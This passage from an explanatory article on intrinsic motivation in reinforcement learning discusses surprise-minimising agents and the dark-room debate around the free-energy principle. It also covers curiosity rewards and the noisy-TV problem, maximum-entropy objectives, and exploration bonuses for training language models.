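| Game | Novelty-seeking agent | Surprise-minimising agent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom (DefendTheLine) | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
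| Tetris | +1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Gravitar | +30.8 | −26.5 | +4.3 |
| Berzerk | +17.2 | −2.9 | +14.3 |

They treat a clearly negative sum as a sign of instability. Most Atari games don't have one, so they expect SMiRL to do poorly on those games. But the sum can hide a large effect. In Gravitar, the surprise-minimising agent lowered entropy by 26.5, and the sum is positive only because the novelty-seeking agent raised entropy by even more.

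The tests also suited SMiRL because their failures, such as a full board or a fall, were unusual states. Where failures are unusual, SMiRL can supplement an ordinary reward. When the humanoid was learning to walk, adding SMiRL sped up learning and reduced falls. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added it to a simulated energy-pricing system, and energy use became more consistent.

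### The dark-room problem

SMiRL draws on the free-energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. The theory holds that living things survive by keeping surprise low, or more exactly by minimising free energy, an upper bound on surprise. Critics object that an animal with this goal should find a dark, empty room and stay there.

Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debate the objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, written as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that surprise depends on what an animal expects. If p(s) is how often it has a sensation s and m(s) is the probability its internal model gives to s, its average surprise is

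−Σ p(s) log m(s)

Suppose the model gives darkness a probability of 1% and divides the rest equally among ten livelier scenes. In a dark room, the animal's sensations have zero entropy, but its surprise is −log 0.01, or 4.6. If it instead spends equal time in each of the ten scenes, the entropy rises to 2.3 but its average surprise falls to 2.3, so it should leave the dark room. Friston adds that species that have evolved to live in caves would not find darkness surprising.

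This calculation explains why the animal leaves the room but not why it would keep moving, because staying with one of the ten scenes forever also gives an average surprise of 2.3. Standing still becomes surprising only if the model covers sequences of scenes and assigns a high probability to the scene changing. Friston says that an animal's model must include wandering between states.

Thornton, the information theorist, replies that almost any behaviour can reduce surprise under some model. He imagines four camera robots at a football ground that all minimise surprise but respond differently to a pink blob. One crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's outline, and another does nothing because its model expects blobs. The third wanders off until it finds a tartan flag, and the last identifies a pink elephant and flees. Friston answers that evolution would select the model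 with the lowest average surprise in a given environment. He accepts that this involves a tautology and compares it to the one in natural selection, where the fittest are those that survive.

Sun and Firestone (2020) develop this criticism in *The Dark Room Problem*. They argue that hunger would not drive the animal out, because growing hunger in a dark room is easy to predict. Friston's answer requires people to predict that they will not stay in dark rooms. Sun and Firestone think this is either false or trivially true, since "we predicted that we would" could explain any behaviour. They compare this explanation to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky criticised as empty. An animal could also remove a prediction error by changing the prediction, as people do when they stop expecting to drink when thirsty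 during a religious fast.

Two replies appeared in the same journal. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue that animals leave dark rooms because they must explore to reduce prediction error in the long term. Sun and Firestone had already objected that some things people do, such as dancing or reading poetry, don't seem to serve this purpose. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) argue that some predictions carry more weight, which they call precision. Predictions about bodily needs have high precision from birth, while others gain it through habit or social learning. This could explain why a thirsty animal drinks instead of revising its prediction. But unless researchers can measure precision independently of behaviour, they could still fit the theory to any action afterwards.

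SMiRL is easier to test because its model comes from the agent's own record of the episode. In theory, the agent would stay in a dark room if one were available. The safe room in the maze is much like a dark room, and so is a shelter that Berseth and colleagues imagine a robot building against bad weather. The agent learns useful skills because such places are hard to reach or maintain.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

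Curiosity rewards do the opposite of SMiRL by rewarding surprise. A network predicts what the agent will observe next, and the reward is the squared error ‖f − φ‖², where f is the prediction and φ is a numerical summary of the actual observation. As the network learns to predict a place, the reward there falls and the agent goes elsewhere.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments with surprise as their only reward. One version scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, and another passed several levels of Super Mario Bros. Like the SMiRL agents in Tetris, the curious agents often learned to stay alive, but they did so because dying returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

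Curiosity can also help an agent find a distant reward. In a nine-room maze with a reward only at the end, agents without curiosity never found the goal, while curious agents usually learned to reach it every time.

This reward fails when part of the environment is random, because even the best prediction then leaves some error, as in weather forecasting. If a pixel is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, the best prediction is 0.5, which always has a squared error of 0.25. An agent could therefore earn more by watching a television showing static than by exploring a corridor it can learn to predict. When Burda and colleagues put a television in the maze and let agents change the channel, the agents learned much more slowly, although some eventually reached the goal consistently.

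Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) write in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* that researchers have known about this problem since 1991. One remedy is to predict only features that the agent can affect, but this fails if the agent has a remote control for the noisy TV. Mavor-Parker and colleagues instead estimate the unavoidable noise and subtract it from the prediction error. In the pixel example, a perfect estimate would reduce the reward to 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

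The oldest remedy rewards a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, revived it as Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), where the reward is approximately

log(previous error) − log(current error)

If an update halves the error for a corridor, the reward is log 2, or 0.69. The error for the static does not fall, so the reward is zero.

The test of LPM used a simulated car that had to explore a range of positions and speeds. In the noisy version, one action replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. The table shows how much of the range each agent explored.

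| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several networks | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Error in features the agent can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |

Noise hurt LPM the least, but two of the other methods explored more when there was no noise. LPM's lead over the disagreement method in the noisy version could be chance, because there were only five runs and LPM's results varied widely.

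An agent can cover more ground without learning more. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), which also rewards agents for improving their predictions, measures learning directly. The agents explore a grid in which half the squares show 200 new random pixels on every visit, and the paper tests how well they learn to predict the other half.

Neither rewarding nor penalising surprise suits every environment. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that switches between seeking and avoiding surprise, depending on which gives it more influence over how much surprise it experiences.

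### Rewarding varied actions

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning rewards variety in the agent's own choices. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), a well-known method of this kind, maximises the sum over all steps of

E[reward + α H(π)]

where H(π) is the entropy of the policy's action probabilities in the current state and α sets the weight of the entropy term. As α approaches zero, the objective becomes ordinary expected reward. For a single decision, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(expected reward/α). This is the earlier formula for a KL penalty with a reference model that treats all actions equally.

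In the gamble example, the three kinds of objective give different results.

| Objective | Chance of gambling | Average result | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 100% | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Variance penalty, β = 0.02 | 0% | 10.0 | 0 |
| Maximum entropy, α = 1 | 88% | 11.8 | 11.3 |
| Maximum entropy, α = 10 | 55% | 11.1 | 9.0 |

The entropy term makes the agent's choices less predictable. Here it also makes the agent's results steadier, but only because the option with the lower average is the safe one, and the agent now chooses it more often. If the safe option had the higher average, the same term would make the agent gamble more often, and its results would vary more.

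Over many steps, the entropy term also favours situations in which several actions are acceptable. Suppose one route earns 10 points but allows only one correct action at each of ten steps, while another earns 9 points and allows four equally good actions at each step. With α = 0.1, the second route gets an entropy bonus of 10 × 0.1 × log 4, or about 1.4, so the agent prefers it, with a total of about 10.4. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) found that this kind of objective improves exploration and robustness but can cause failure in control tasks that need precise actions.

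### Exploration rewards for language models

Language models face an exploration problem similar to that of the agents in the nine-room maze. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, explains that a model has to find a rare sequence of correct steps before it can learn much. Controlling entropy, as in the mathematics experiments described earlier, keeps more options available to the model but does not distinguish new ideas from ones it has already tried. Unlike a reward for sets of attempts, a novelty bonus can still favour some attempts over others when all of them fail.

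*Count Counts* (2025) rewards a model for reasoning it has rarely produced. Long answers almost never repeat word for word, so exact counts would be useless, and a "coin flipping network" estimates them instead. On each visit to a state, the network learns to predict a new random value of −1 or +1. Its best prediction under squared error is the average of the values so far, and after n visits the expected square of that average is 1/n. Similar states share predictions, so a new state that resembles many old ones gets a high estimated count. The paper reports more varied reasoning and better results than strong existing methods on difficult reasoning tests.

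*CDE* (2025) measures curiosity by the perplexity of the model's own answer and by disagreement among several networks that estimate future reward. The method improved accuracy on mathematics tests. The paper also describes a "calibration collapse" during ordinary training, in which the model's confidence stops matching its accuracy, and suggests that rewarding only the final answer causes it.

Rewarding improbable text can recreate the noisy-television problem, because a string of random words is always hard to predict. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) adds a penalty so that a few extremely unlikely tokens cannot dominate its curiosity reward. Without an answer key, the method rewards answers that the model's reasoning consistently supports. It also rewards novelty, because it needs different answers to compare and these can become rarer as training continues.
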